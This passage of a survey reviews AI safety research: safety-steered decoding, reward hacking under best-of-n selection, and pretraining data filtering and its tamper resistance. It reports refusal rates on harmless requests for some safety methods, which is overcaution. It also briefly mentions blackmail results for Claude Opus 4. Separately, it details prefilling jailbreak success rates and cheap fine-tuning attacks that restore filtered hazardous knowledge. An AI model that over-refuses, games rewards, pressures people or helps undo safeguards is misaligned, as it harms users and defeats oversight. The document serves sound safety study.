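Chittepu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained the two scoring models on BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately, and calibrated λ on 2,000 of its prompts with 20 answers each. For Llama, best-of-20 without a safety penalty had an average harm score of −3.50, where lower is safer. A budget of −4 led to a λ of 0.605 and a measured score of −4.13. A budget of −4.5 raised λ to 17.4, and no λ could meet a budget of −5. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the base model writes, so any penalty has a limited effect if the model rarely gives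 very safe answers.

They then compared the methods on 1,024 further prompts from the same dataset. The fine-tuned baselines included Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with separate reward and harm models, and SafeDPO, a variant of DPO. Published reward and harm models scored the answers, and GPT-4o-mini also rated both qualities from 1 to 10.

The published models and GPT-4o-mini both judged Safe-RLHF to have the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-n with LARA was the strongest decoding method. The published models rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two methods about equal.

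The published reward model rated all the methods that steer token by token as less helpful than the SFT-only model, although their answers were less harmful. Part of the problem is a distribution shift. ARGS, one of these methods, scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete answers. The value function from Controlled Decoding, which is trained on unfinished text, did best in this group. Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic when it is applied to single tokens, because they derive λ for complete answers.

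The two judges gave different results on whether the safety penalty had any effect. By the published models' ratings, best-of-n gave very harmful answers without the penalty, and the calibrated λ corrected this. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were nearly the same with no penalty, the calibrated penalty, and a penalty more than three times as large. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. They conclude that both of GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflect one general quality, and they recommend relying on the published models.

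They may be right about GPT-4o-mini, but the research group that released the published judges also created Safe-RLHF and BeaverTails, the dataset LARA's scoring models were trained on. The penalty's benefit therefore appears only with judges closely related to the scores LARA optimises. A blind comparison by people would be better evidence.

LARA does not change the language model's weights, but it does require training reward and harm models. Chittepu and colleagues trained these on two A100 graphics processors, the same number they used for SafeDPO, and used four for Safe-RLHF. At inference, best-of-20 generates 20 answers per prompt and scores each twice, whereas a fine-tuned model generates one.

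### Intervening only when an answer looks unsafe

Most decoding methods change the probabilities of all tokens, even when the base model would have given a good answer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid this. A small network uses the base model's activations to estimate the chance that the finished answer will be safe. The method rejects any token that brings this estimate below a threshold and otherwise samples normally from the base model. If every candidate token is rejected, it picks the one with the highest estimate.

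Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share of the answers that would have been safe without it. In the tests, the measured share was close to the chosen one.

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with unsteered models and three other decoding methods, including Controlled Decoding, on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. All four decoding methods used the same safety estimates. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to those of the base model. The filter was about the same as the other methods or slightly better on both helpfulness and computing cost.

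One of their tests added random noise to the safety estimates. These are the shares of harmless answers, with standard errors of about 2 to 3 percentage points:

| Prompts | No steering | Controlled Decoding | Filter | Controlled Decoding, heavy noise | Filter, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 89% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
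| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 87% | 89.5% |

The heavy noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates. The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, but in the comparisons without noise, only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The results also depend on the settings. The researchers ran Controlled Decoding at the weakest strength in the study's range to match the filter's threshold. They set the filter so that it could interfere with 45, 85 and 65 per cent of safe answers on the three datasets. The safety gains in the table therefore come from a filter that intervened often, and a more selective one would prevent less harm.

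Llama 3.1 8B labelled the data that trained the safety estimates and also judged the final answers. If Llama misses some kind of harm, the filter learns to miss it and the evaluation doesn't count it. None of the alternatives in the comparison changes the weights, so the study doesn't show whether further safety training would have worked better.

### Attacks and running time

Lin and Zhang (2026) measured safety and speed in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. Their method, GGRO, intervenes where the base model is most uncertain about the next token. It uses the reward model's gradient to find a token that should raise the reward, lets the base model continue from there, and keeps the best of a few attempts.

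To test safety, they used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer and the model continues it. MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, measured reasoning. All the results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with the same 8-billion-parameter reward model:

| Method | Attacks that succeed | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
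| No steering | 54.0% | 44.1% | |
| ARGS (single tokens) | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Rejection sampling | 47.1% | 53.2% | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| CBS (segments) | 34.9% | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| CARDS (segments) | 35.6% | 50.3% | 528 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 |

Even the best method let a quarter of the attacks through. GGRO also refused 3.6 per cent of a set of harmless questions, compared with 0.4 per cent for best-of-64 and 6 per cent without steering. Its speed advantage depends on the task. For 100 chat prompts with answers of at most 150 tokens, it took 252 minutes, while best-of-64 took 201 and CARDS took 92.

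With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a weaker reward model, best-of-64 lowered the success rate of attacks only from 67.8 to 65.9 per cent. Lin and Zhang changed both models at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the reduction so small.

The base models in these 2026 comparisons have roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The prompts are in English, and each test judges a single reply. An agent may take dozens of steps that each look harmless but together cause harm, and a scorer trained on single replies has no examples of this. The blackmail results for Claude Opus 4 also suggest that safety measured in chat may not carry over to agents.

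### When a higher score means a worse answer

The standard way to study over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. They then optimised answers against one of the imitations and scored them with the gold model. Under strong optimisation, the gold score eventually fell with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

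*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to decoding. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The imitation reward models had about 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. In many runs, the gold score first rose with n and then fell. In others, the imitation model's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the best choice was not to steer.

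Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded measure of quality, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too general. Suppose an answer is good if its score falls between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the base model's answers or in the top 1 per cent, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 31 per cent of the time at n = 1, 42 per cent at n = 3, 18 per cent at n = 15 and 63 per cent at n = 100. The conclusion does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which is the usual picture of over-optimisation.

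Their remedy, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. A single setting controls how strongly it favours them. In one simulation, the reward model was wrong only about the 5 per cent of answers it scored highest. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the right setting earned about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. To find that setting, a developer needs to know the true quality of a sample of answers, for instance from a more expensive judge.

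A gold reward model is only a model, so these experiments measure disagreement between two models. Tests with known answers avoid this problem and show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows, but it keeps rising with a more pessimistic scoring method. Lin and Zhang found the same rise and fall on MMLU-Pro as they increased n from 2 to 48, and the average reward kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

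Best-of-n can return unsafe answers even with a safety filter in front of the reward model, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. The filter mistakenly accepts a few unsafe answers, and best-of-n then picks the accepted answer with the highest reward. Suppose one sample in 100 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than any safe answer. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63 per cent of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99 per cent.

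The experiment used 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, with 256 answers to each from Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged which were actually unsafe. With one sample, 9.1 per cent of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe, compared with 13.4 per cent with 256 samples. In most of these cases a safe answer had also passed the filter, but the reward model had scored an unsafe one higher.

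Wachi and colleagues then replaced Beaver with Skywork, a newer reward model, and changed nothing else. The share of unsafe answers at 256 samples fell to 6.8 per cent, and more sampling now made the system safer. The filter's error rate was the same with both reward models, so it could not have predicted the difference. A developer would have to test the filter and the reward model together, at the number of samples planned for use.

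They also tried a cautious selection rule similar to InferenceTimePessimism. It limited the increase with Beaver, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7 per cent of the time, more than plain best-of-n. The rule limits how far selection can favour unsafe answers that pass the filter, but it cannot identify them.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

Masking invalid tokens can guarantee valid JSON, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the content worse. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam and colleagues (2024), which compared free text with several levels of format restriction. Reasoning scores fell under the restrictions, and stricter formats generally lowered them further. Classification scores were less affected and sometimes improved.

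The order of the fields caused part of the drop in accuracy. In one reasoning task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON output always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model could not use the reasoning to reach its answer. This would hurt accuracy with or without a mask.

The company .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding, published a reply later in 2024 called *Say What You Mean*. It argued that the study had given the model worse prompts for structured output than for free text. When .txt repeated three of the reasoning tasks with comparable prompts and a field for reasoning before the answer, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with constraints than without. The company has a commercial interest in this result, but *JSONSchemaBench* later also found that constraints improved results, by up to 4 per cent. The mask in Loula and colleagues' database test also helped a little.

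These results suggest that a mask does little harm to reasoning if the format lets the model reason freely before it answers. Training the model to suit its grammar, as in *GrammarRL*, raises scores above those from masking alone, although some of that gain may come from extra practice at the task.

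## Experiments that remove knowledge from pretraining data

Data filtering, unlike controlled decoding, changes what the model knows, but it guarantees only that the model doesn't train on the removed documents. Only experiments can show how much the model still learns about the subject and how easily someone could teach it the rest. A clean experiment requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without.

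Researchers have published several such experiments since 2025, mostly on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Filtering usually made the model worse at the subject the developer wanted to remove, called the forget domain, and did little harm elsewhere. The results conflict on how long the effect lasts under further training.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text about biological threats and some without. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose users can fine-tune away a trained refusal. They targeted for removal a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, namely the biology and laboratory techniques that someone planning an attack would also need. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

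The filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. This plain text search needs little computation, and it cleared 91.58 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents picks out the flagged documents that are really on the subject, since a public-health notice, for example, may mention pathogens without teaching anything dangerous. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

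The "strong" filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, cutting 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept flagged documents that the classifier classified as harmless, so it removed only 4.96 per cent. Nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents were kept this way, which suggests that the strong filter probably removed a good deal of ordinary biology. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

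Each WMDP-Bio question has four possible answers. In the usual format, the model is given all four and picks a letter, so it can gain points by ruling out implausible options. In the cloze format, the model is given only the question and is scored on which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. On the cloze test, the filtered models scored close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model in the usual format. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology.

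To test tamper resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when they relate to a forbidden subject. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This result is encouraging for companies that adapt open models to their own purposes.

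The filter was unusually well matched to the test, though, because its key terms came from documents published with the benchmark. The attack was also small: 305 million tokens is 0.055 per cent of the tokens used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many more. They expect the difficulty of getting good data to limit attackers instead, since creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

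Filtering did not stop models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 further questions from scientific abstracts and placed the relevant abstract before each question. The filtered models then answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A model with web search can find such text itself, so a filter tested on a chat model may offer much less protection when the same model works as an agent.

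O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for removing precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training data. They found it much less reliable for preventing toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering text about AI to change a model's behavior raises the same difficulty.

### Smaller effects at Anthropic and OpenAI

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At the chosen threshold, the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent (each ±0.4 points). Since guessing gives 25 per cent, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on code, prose, mathematics and general knowledge, including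 ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly.

That is a much weaker effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the cloze score fell almost to chance. The unfiltered Anthropic model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment could show only a small difference. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues found that a filter can suffer from distribution shift. They had no labelled documents, so they compared their classifiers on harmful and harmless texts written by language models. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of what to flag, slightly ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried applying the small model first and Sonnet second. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful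 questions than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small model alone lowered the score. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic texts used to rank the classifiers.

In a running series of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) found it hard to reconcile these two studies with "OpenAI's negative results", but did not name a paper. The likely source is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way, to do better on biology tests. After they trained both models not to refuse,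 the two scored about the same on those tests, as they did on general tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

The OpenAI result is weak evidence against filtering. The two models may differ in many other ways, any of which could hide an effect, and a model can still learn a lot about a subject from half the data. *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed only in their data, and its filter removed every document it flagged. But judging by the OpenAI result, developers who only reduce a subject's share of the data should not expect much effect.

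### Filtering single tokens

Document filters miss short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A document filter would have to discard a great deal of English to catch every such sentence. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier that labels individual tokens. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

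A developer can treat the labelled tokens in two ways. Suppose a football report contains the sentence "The striker took ibuprofen for the swelling". Under loss masking, the model receives "ibuprofen" as input and can use it to predict the words that follow, but it isn't trained to predict "ibuprofen" itself. SFT treats users' questions in the same way. Under removal, the developer also replaces the word with a placeholder, so it never reaches the model. Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about what the masked words mean. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

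Rathi and Radford measured the effect mainly by loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A higher loss means worse predictions. They varied the share of filtered tokens from 3 to 50 per cent, using models with 521 million parameters. When the two methods gave the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering.

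They then asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered models did. To match their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of that model's computation with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th with token removal. They call this a compute slowdown of about 30-fold and 7,000-fold. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

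The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, needs some caution because it appears to depend on extending the trend line beyond the models tested. Those models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on amounts of text roughly proportional to their size, so the largest needed only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would therefore correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any of them.

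Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering, because this method directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on medical exams too. The filtered models scored around chance on two of the exams and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the token-filtered models' written answers to common health questions as about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect.

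Rathi and Radford report that refusal training on medical questions generalised better in token-filtered models than in the unfiltered one. A model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising medical questions that it should refuse, and researchers who filtered toxic text had met a similar problem.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

The 7,000-fold figure measures only how little the model knows when pretraining ends. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how much training someone else would need to teach it the removed knowledge, and both found that it took very little.

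In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Protein language models predict the amino acids in a protein instead of the words in a text. Developers usually release them with open weights, and the models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

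Filtering had more effect on larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. One test measured the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) between the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

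The loss of ability was uneven across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78 per cent of the damage to the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions of viral sequences. For mutations, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of damage only in retroviruses. An average over a whole forget domain can therefore hide parts that the filter hardly affected.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins brought the average back to the unfiltered model's level. At 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79. It used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining. The cost rose with model size, from well under a dollar for the smallest models, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. These prices exclude the work of finding data, but most protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for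 each combination of size and filter, so chance may have affected the comparison between sizes.

They also estimate that a single fine-tuning run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and they describe it as recovering the lost performance. But the filtered models in that experiment still performed well below the unfiltered one at the end of fine-tuning, so $50 would pay for the attack but not for a full recovery.

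Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as the forget domain and removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical articles, and counted how many tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles. A model with about a billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, or 0.0005 per cent of the number used in pretraining.

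Their remedy is to train the model against the subject during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which makes the actual next token in those documents less probable. The table shows how many millions of tokens of fine-tuning it took to undo each method. RMU, the only post-training method in the comparison, disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the subject.

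| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression increased the amount of fine-tuning needed by a factor of about 20, and its advantage grew with model size. General text prediction barely suffered, though performance on biology fell somewhat. Still, 2.09 million tokens is very little fine-tuning. At the efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, it takes about 40 seconds on one H100 for a model of this size. Glarou and Jaggi state that fine-tuning undid every method they tested.

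Filtering alone also showed no sign of becoming more durable in larger models, unlike in the protein study. Token filtering took only about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, although it had looked about 200 times as effective when measured by compute slowdown.

These figures are hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, where 305 million tokens did not close the gap. Part of the explanation is probably that the two papers define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi consider a model recovered once it predicts PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model that has had no such fine-tuning. Some of that improvement may come from learning how medical articles are written, which requires little medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested models with factual questions. In the DETER experiments, too, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions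 than models that were only filtered, long after both had passed the PubMed threshold.

The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi chose the most effective training settings for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. A poorly tuned attack can make a safeguard look more durable than it is, so the lower estimates are the safer guide to what a competent attacker would need.

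### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning

Even if filtering keeps information out of a model's weights, it does not guarantee that an attacker will need much time to put it there. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another.

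Their simplest counterexample is a model with one parameter, a. The input x is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is

a × x

The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the correct answer, so the mutual information between the two is zero. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on correct examples minimises the squared error

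½ × (a − 1)²

The slope of this function at *a* = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, after which every answer is correct. Under perfect filtering, another part of the model can learn a harmless task while *a* stays at 0. The released weights then contain no information about the removed examples, but the model still learns the forbidden task in one step.

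The example works because the input already contains the answer and only the connection is missing. Similarly, a language model trained on general biology may already have most of the knowledge that a removed topic builds on. Any guarantee based on mutual information alone must also hold for the one-parameter model, so it cannot ensure more than one step of resistance.

A second construction shows that retained information need not make relearning faster. The model has a single parameter, which is also its output and starts at 0. The model trains with a step size of 0.1 on one harmful example, whose label is 1 or −1, then on 50 harmless examples labelled 0. The harmful example moves the parameter to 0.1 or −0.1, and the harmless ones shrink it to about 0.0005 in size. The parameter's sign still matches the harmful label, so no information has been lost. But the model would take practically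 as long to relearn that label as one that had never seen it.

Rosati and colleagues then challenged *Deep Ignorance* itself. The same model can be written with different numbers in its weights and produce the same outputs, and gradient descent may learn faster from one version than from another. They fine-tuned the published models on WMDP-Bio questions after such a change. These are the accuracies after 293 updates, averaged over three runs:

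| Model | Questions used in the attack | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewriting required almost no resources and left the filtered model's original answers unchanged, yet it eliminated the gap on the questions used in the attack. An unfiltered model could also be made to look about as resistant as a filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that, once these effects are taken into account, filtering may provide "little to no" tamper resistance.

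The data support a narrower conclusion, because the rewritten filtered model closed only about 60 per cent of the gap on held-out questions, which better measure whether a model has learned the subject. Most of these figures had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across three runs, and the attack lasted only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study. The main comparison is also between a faster version of the filtered model and the ordinary version of the unfiltered one, which an attacker might be able to speed up too.

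The proof doesn't depend on these experiments. It also doesn't rule out that filtering slows attackers in practice, as Rosati and colleagues say. A guarantee would need a limit on how much progress any permitted attack could make, and knowing what was in the training data doesn't provide one.

### Whether a capable model could reconstruct what was removed

When O'Brien announced the *Deep Ignorance* results in 2025, a reader objected that removing explicit instructions might not be enough. A model that has never read about bombs could still know enough physics and chemistry to design "a compact device" that releases a lot of energy very quickly. News reports and fiction would supply further hints. Preventing this would require removing so much science or reasoning ability that the model would lose much of its value. The reader added that language models had so far been poor at this kind of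 invention, but that smarter ones might not be.

The experiments offer some support for this. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements from only non-viral proteins, all of which the filter had permitted. The model's rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained well behind.

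Other evidence suggests that larger models do not reconstruct the missing knowledge. If they did, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should shrink with size, but it grew in the experiments on medical text and on proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some viral families did little damage to predictions for the others, and that the models needed data from a family to predict it well.

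These results don't settle whether filtering works for the most capable models. The largest model in the two studies had 3 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured how well a model predicts text or protein sequences. They didn't let it reason for hours, run calculations or combine results from many papers. Reasoning can't replace a measurement that is missing from the model's training data and its inputs, so a subject that consists largely of experimental results is harder to reconstruct than one that follows from known principles. Filtering is therefore likely to work better for some subjects than for others, and a benchmark of recalled facts can't show which subjects a strong reasoner could reconstruct.

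An agent that can search for the removed knowledge may not need to reconstruct it. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with search tools would add little, because a person could use the same tools directly. By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien no longer thought so. In the post, O'Brien describes a "tremendous" benefit from running AI agents around the clock, even for someone who can already program, and fears that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models, and expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models become more capable.

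### What filtering costs

Running the filter takes little compute. The larger drawback is the loss of useful knowledge outside the forget domain, mainly in neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 and on biology questions by 0.44, while the loss on general questions hardly changed. An average over many subjects can easily hide such damage.

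Widening the filter also brings diminishing returns. Maiwald and colleagues extended the filter for 650-million-parameter protein models from human-infecting viruses to all viruses and their close relatives. This removed 42 times as many entries, but the damage to viral predictions grew only 1.6-fold. The wider filter did almost no harm to predictions for other proteins, but medicine and biology have much more in common than viral and non-viral proteins apparently do.

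In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a more general argument against discarding text. They tested the filters that developers use to remove low-quality web pages by training models on filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of the web. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better without any filter if they trained for long enough, with repeated passes over the same sample.

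Mohri and colleagues project that, for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on the unfiltered text would start to outperform training on filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run in the estimate they cite. They expect quality filters to remain worthwhile until training runs reach that scale.

Their experiments don't test the removal of dangerous knowledge, which is meant to make the model worse at something. The amounts removed also differ greatly. One standard quality filter kept 13 per cent of the text and another about 2 per cent, whereas the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept over 90 per cent of documents. The study does suggest that discarded text becomes more valuable as computation grows, so the loss from an over-broad safety filter may grow too.

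Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words shuffled into random order to the training data. Sufficiently large models improved with these pages, perhaps because related words still appeared close together. If a model can learn from a shuffled page, it may also learn something about a forbidden subject from scattered mentions that are too brief for a document filter to catch.

### Isolating knowledge in removable modules

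Filtering pretraining data produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to vetted laboratories but withhold it from everyone else would have to pretrain two models. Modular pretraining is meant to achieve the same separation in a single training run.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM, which the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model, grouped into one module per sensitive subject. The model trains on ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a text about virology, GRAM freezes the general weights and updates only the virology module. The model can still use its general knowledge to predict that text, but what it learns from the text goes into the module. After training, the developer can delete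 or keep each module, so one training run with four modules yields 16 possible combinations.

The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data, without harming general performance. This held for models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module made a larger difference in larger models. The tests measured text prediction rather than performance on practical tasks. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

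GRAM shares most of filtering's weaknesses. Someone still has to label the training text, and some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, so if filtering is as easy to undo as the DETER experiments suggest, GRAM probably is too. Its advantage is greatest for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and can give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version without the module. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the module first, and anyone with suitable data can then try to teach the model the subject again.

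## Experiments that shape conduct through pretraining and midtraining text

*Deep Ignorance* found that bad conduct is harder to filter out of a model than technical knowledge. Deceit and recklessness appear in every kind of text, and a model that has rarely seen them may not recognise them. Other researchers have kept the bad text and labelled it, or added text that portrays the conduct they want.

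### Whether to delete harmful text or label it

An early comparison favoured labels. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried five ways of using human preferences during pretraining, on three tasks. The best was conditional training, which keeps all the text but attaches the score that a reward model gave it. The model learns

P(next token | earlier tokens, score)

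and at run time the developer asks for text with a high score. FUDGE reaches a distribution of this kind with a separate classifier, whereas conditional training builds it into the weights. The models satisfied the preferences much better than models that learned bad habits in ordinary pretraining and had to unlearn them in fine-tuning. They also did as well on other tasks. But the reward model's mistakes become part of the training, and anyone who can set the score can ask for a low one.

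*Safety Pretraining* (2025) marks harmful content with a special token, and also filters web text, rewrites unsafe documents, and adds examples of refusals and moral education. One of its rewriting prompts turns a document into a conversation between a parent and a child of about twelve. The conversation keeps the original ideas, but the parent explains why each troubling one is sensitive, and every sentence has to be safe out of context.

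In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared the resulting model, SafeLM, with small models of their own. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better but refused 33.2 per cent of harmless requests, about twice the rate of their models. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model on their own data instead, it refused only 17.3 per cent of harmless requests, but more jailbreaks succeeded. Some of SafeLM's resistance therefore probably came from a general readiness to refuse.

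Their own method leaves harmful documents in place and inserts comments. A classifier rates every document for harm. A language model then writes a short first-person comment on each harmful document, and on an equal quantity of harmless text, assessing the content against a written constitution. About a tenth of all documents get a comment, and the comments average 53 tokens.

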